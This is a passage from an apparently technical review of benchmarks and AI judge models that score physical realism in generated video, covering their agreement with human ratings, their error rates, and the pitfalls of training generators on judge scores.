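The human study left out RBench's top two models, Wan 2.6 and Seedance 1.5 Pro. It also left out Sora v2 Pro, whose rank of 17th out of 25 is the most surprising result. Deng and colleagues attribute that rank to a gap between models for consumer media and models for simulation. They may be right, but they had no human scores to confirm the low rank, and about 50 of Sora's 650 videos were missing.

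A high correlation is even weaker evidence when it covers fewer models. VBench's check used four, and with that few an ordinary correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. WBench's rank correlations of at least 0.94 cover four to six models. A random scorer would reach 0.94 one time in 24 with four models and one time in 120 with six.

PhyGenEval, the scoring procedure for PhyGenBench, has a rank correlation of 0.81 with people over 512 separate videos, which is much harder to achieve than a high correlation over model averages. That figure is for the full procedure, which combines GPT-4o with open models. With open models alone, the correlation falls to 0.66, so the higher figure doesn't apply to tests that use only those. The videos also come from 2024 generators, which made many glaring errors, and the scorer may agree less with people on the subtler errors of current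 generators.

### Errors that cancel in the average

An automatic scorer can rank videos well and still give scores that are too high. PhyGenEval's average score exceeds the human average for all eight generators, by 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true gap is probably larger, because Meng and colleagues rounded the average of the three human ratings up and the automatic average down. The human ratings cover only 64 of the 160 prompts, which may also have affected the gap.

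The judge model for WorldModelBench gives 13 of the 14 models higher scores than people do. Li and colleagues report an average error of 4.1% when each model's total score from the judge is compared with its total from people. But on held-out videos, the trained judge got between 16% and 32% of labels wrong, depending on the group of criteria and the prompting method.

Both figures can be true because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. If 80 of 100 clips obey a law and 20 violate it, a judge might fail 10 of the 80 and pass 15 of the 20. It is then wrong about 25 clips, but its pass rate of 85% is only 5 points too high.

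The judge's bias has little effect on how models rank, since only two of the 91 pairs of models change order between the human and automatic totals. But the size of the bias varies between models. It added 0.55 points to Runway's score of 8.08 and took 0.01 from OpenSora's lowest score. It also cut Runway's gap behind the commercial version of Mochi from 0.29 points to 0.03. Testers who score a new generator with the judge should compare the result with the judge's scores for older models, not with their human scores.

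As a baseline, a judge that always answered "no violation" would be wrong on about 17.5% of WorldModelBench's physics labels, because people marked an average of 82.5% of the physics criteria as satisfied. The trained judge's published error rates on physics are 24% or more. If Li and colleagues counted errors label by label, always answering "no violation" would be more accurate than their judge on physics.

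The held-out videos were also an easy test. For each prompt, the judge was trained on videos from 12 of the 14 generators and tested on the other two, so its training data covered every test scene and included other videos from every generator.

### How well judge models see physics errors

GPT-5.5 makes three times as many errors on physics questions as on questions about objects in FinePhyEval, the test set from *Physics Question Scene Graph* that Gao and colleagues cite. Its accuracy on physics questions is 64.6%, so if its errors were independent, it would answer all three questions on a physics checklist correctly only 27% of the time.

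Whether an AI judge scores videos too high or too low depends on the judge. On videos from Veo 3.1, *PhyGround* found that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14.5% higher than people on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6.3% lower. For one clip of a teapot turning in front of a mirror, people gave the reflection 4.7 out of 5, and Gemini gave it 1.

Asking specific questions brought Gemini's scores closer to people's. With only a general prompt, it gave fluid scenes an average of 1.86, compared with 3.57 from people. Adding two or three questions about what should be visible raised its average to 3.29. Telling a model to reason in writing before answering was less reliable, and raised Claude's average error from 13.1% to 29.8%.

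The team then trained its own judge, PhyJudge-9B, on the human ratings of seven models and tested it on the eighth, Veo 3.1. Its average error was 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Gemini. This test is better than WorldModelBench's because the judge wasn't trained on ratings of the generator it was tested on. But the 3.3% again comes from comparing averages, so a judge that gave every Veo clip the correct average score would have 0% error even if it couldn't tell good clips from bad ones.

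WorldPhy tests automated judges against individual human ratings. Four annotators with robotics experience answered seven yes-or-no questions about each video, such as whether parts pass through each other and whether objects fall and rest naturally. Chu and colleagues held out 1,400 of these ratings, 790 of which were "satisfied", and trained their own judge, WorldPhyReward, on the rest. Unreadable answers from a judge count as wrong.

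| Judge | Correct, all seven criteria | Correct, support and motion | Readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfied" | 56.4% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.1% | 44.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.8% | 50.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.8% | 60.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.1% | 69.0% | 99.7% |
| WorldPhyReward | 73.7% | 65.8% | 100% |

Claude's low score is partly a formatting problem, since about 64% of its readable answers were correct. Qwen3.6-27B, which decides whether a video passes the Last Exam's consistency check, barely beat always giving the same answer. It was right 53.7% of the time on WorldPhy's question about whether objects keep their identity and number, which is close to what that check covers. The model may do better on the Last Exam, where the scenes are simpler and the prompts are written for each task, but a tester should check some of its verdicts by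 eye.

WorldPhyReward has the highest overall accuracy, but it is less accurate than Gemini on the support and motion criterion, one of the two on which all 13 tested world models score lowest. It tended to miss small violations at first, and doubling the weight of violations in its training raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 73.7%.

The labels may be biased towards violations that a language model can detect. When GPT-6 Astra couldn't explain a violation that a person had marked, the annotators looked at the video again. This probably removed some human mistakes, but it may also have removed correct labels for violations that were hard to describe. The 12,000 final ratings cover about 2,000 videos and seven criteria, which is less than one rating per criterion for each video, so they can't show how often two annotators would have agreed.

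WorldPhy also shows how badly a judge can work on new kinds of video. When Chu and colleagues ran WorldModelBench's judge on their robot videos, its physics scores had a correlation of 0.30 with human ratings. They also tested how often it could predict which of two videos people preferred. It was right for 25 of 50 pairs from generators in WorldPhyReward's training data and 26 of 50 pairs from other generators, while WorldPhyReward was right for 39 and 38. WorldPhyReward had the advantage of training on videos of the same 300 tasks, so its accuracy on a new robot in a new room is unknown.

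A team can best protect itself by having three people rate 100 clips from its own generators and tasks, then comparing the judge's answers with the majority vote. With 100 clips, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 4 points, which is small enough to tell a useful judge from one that outputs "yes" for nearly every clip.

### Physics that people can't see

Human ratings are a sensible standard for whether an event happened, such as an object melting or a cup falling before anything touched it, but a poor one for quantities such as the strength of gravity. If gravity in a video is 20% too weak, a cup that falls 80 centimetres lands about 0.05 seconds late, or roughly one frame at 24 frames per second. Almost no viewer would notice this, so a scorer that detected the error would get a lower score for agreement with the raters.

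People also have trouble with hidden properties such as mass and friction, as their 60% score on Physion++ indicates.

The Last Exam's 51.58% is therefore hard to interpret. Some disagreements with people are measurement failures, but others may be errors that the software caught and people missed. The check on animations drawn from the equations avoids this problem but covers only correct motion.

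A fuller check would use animations with errors of a known size. A tester could animate a cup falling under 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of real gravity, then show the clips in mixed order to the scorer, a judge model and some people. The scorer's average should drop with each reduction in gravity. The test would also show the smallest error that the judge and the people notice. If people first object at 40% of real gravity, their approval is enough for a film but is weak evidence that a video is accurate enough for a robot that has to catch the cup.

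This suggests checking a scorer's recognition of events against people's judgments, and its measurements against footage or animations with known values. A benchmark that combines recognition and measurement in one score needs both checks.

### Training a generator on the judge's score

Li and colleagues also used WorldModelBench's judge as a training signal to improve OpenSora, an open text-to-video generator. For each criterion, the judge assigns probabilities to the answers "yes" and "no". The reward is the difference between the two probabilities, summed over all criteria. It changes smoothly with the video's pixels, so the training software can calculate how to adjust the generator to increase it.

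The published evidence consists of example videos from before and after training. The later versions flicker less, an elephant keeps its shape, and a moving boat leaves waves. These clips improved, but without average scores or human ratings, we can't tell how often the training helped or whether it made other clips worse.

A judge's blind spots matter more when a generator is trained on its scores, because the generator gains from anything that raises them. WorldModelBench's scale gives a frozen clip up to 7 points out of 10. Suppose another clip shows an arm that attempts the action but doesn't finish it, deforms and passes through the cup, and the video flickers. That clip gets 6 points, with 2 for instructions, 3 for physics and 1 for quality. A generator trained on this score would learn to move less in scenes where it often fails.

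Training can also replace errors that the judge detects with errors that it misses. Suppose 100 clips contain 40 violations, of which the judge detects 20. If training removes ten of the detected violations, the judge's count falls by 50%, from 20 to 10, while the true total falls by 25%, from 40 to 30. If training instead turns those ten into kinds that the judge misses, the judge's count still falls by 50%, but the true total stays at 40.

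Once a generator has been trained on a judge's score, that score is no longer independent evidence of the generator's quality. The same applies if developers used the judge to choose the best of several training runs. A team that trains this way should keep a second scorer of a different type, such as a law test, out of the process, and measure the amount of motion before and after training. It should also have people compare old and new clips, without knowing which are which, on prompts not used in training. If the judge's score keeps rising while people's preference for the new clips stops growing, the team should go back to the last version that people preferred.
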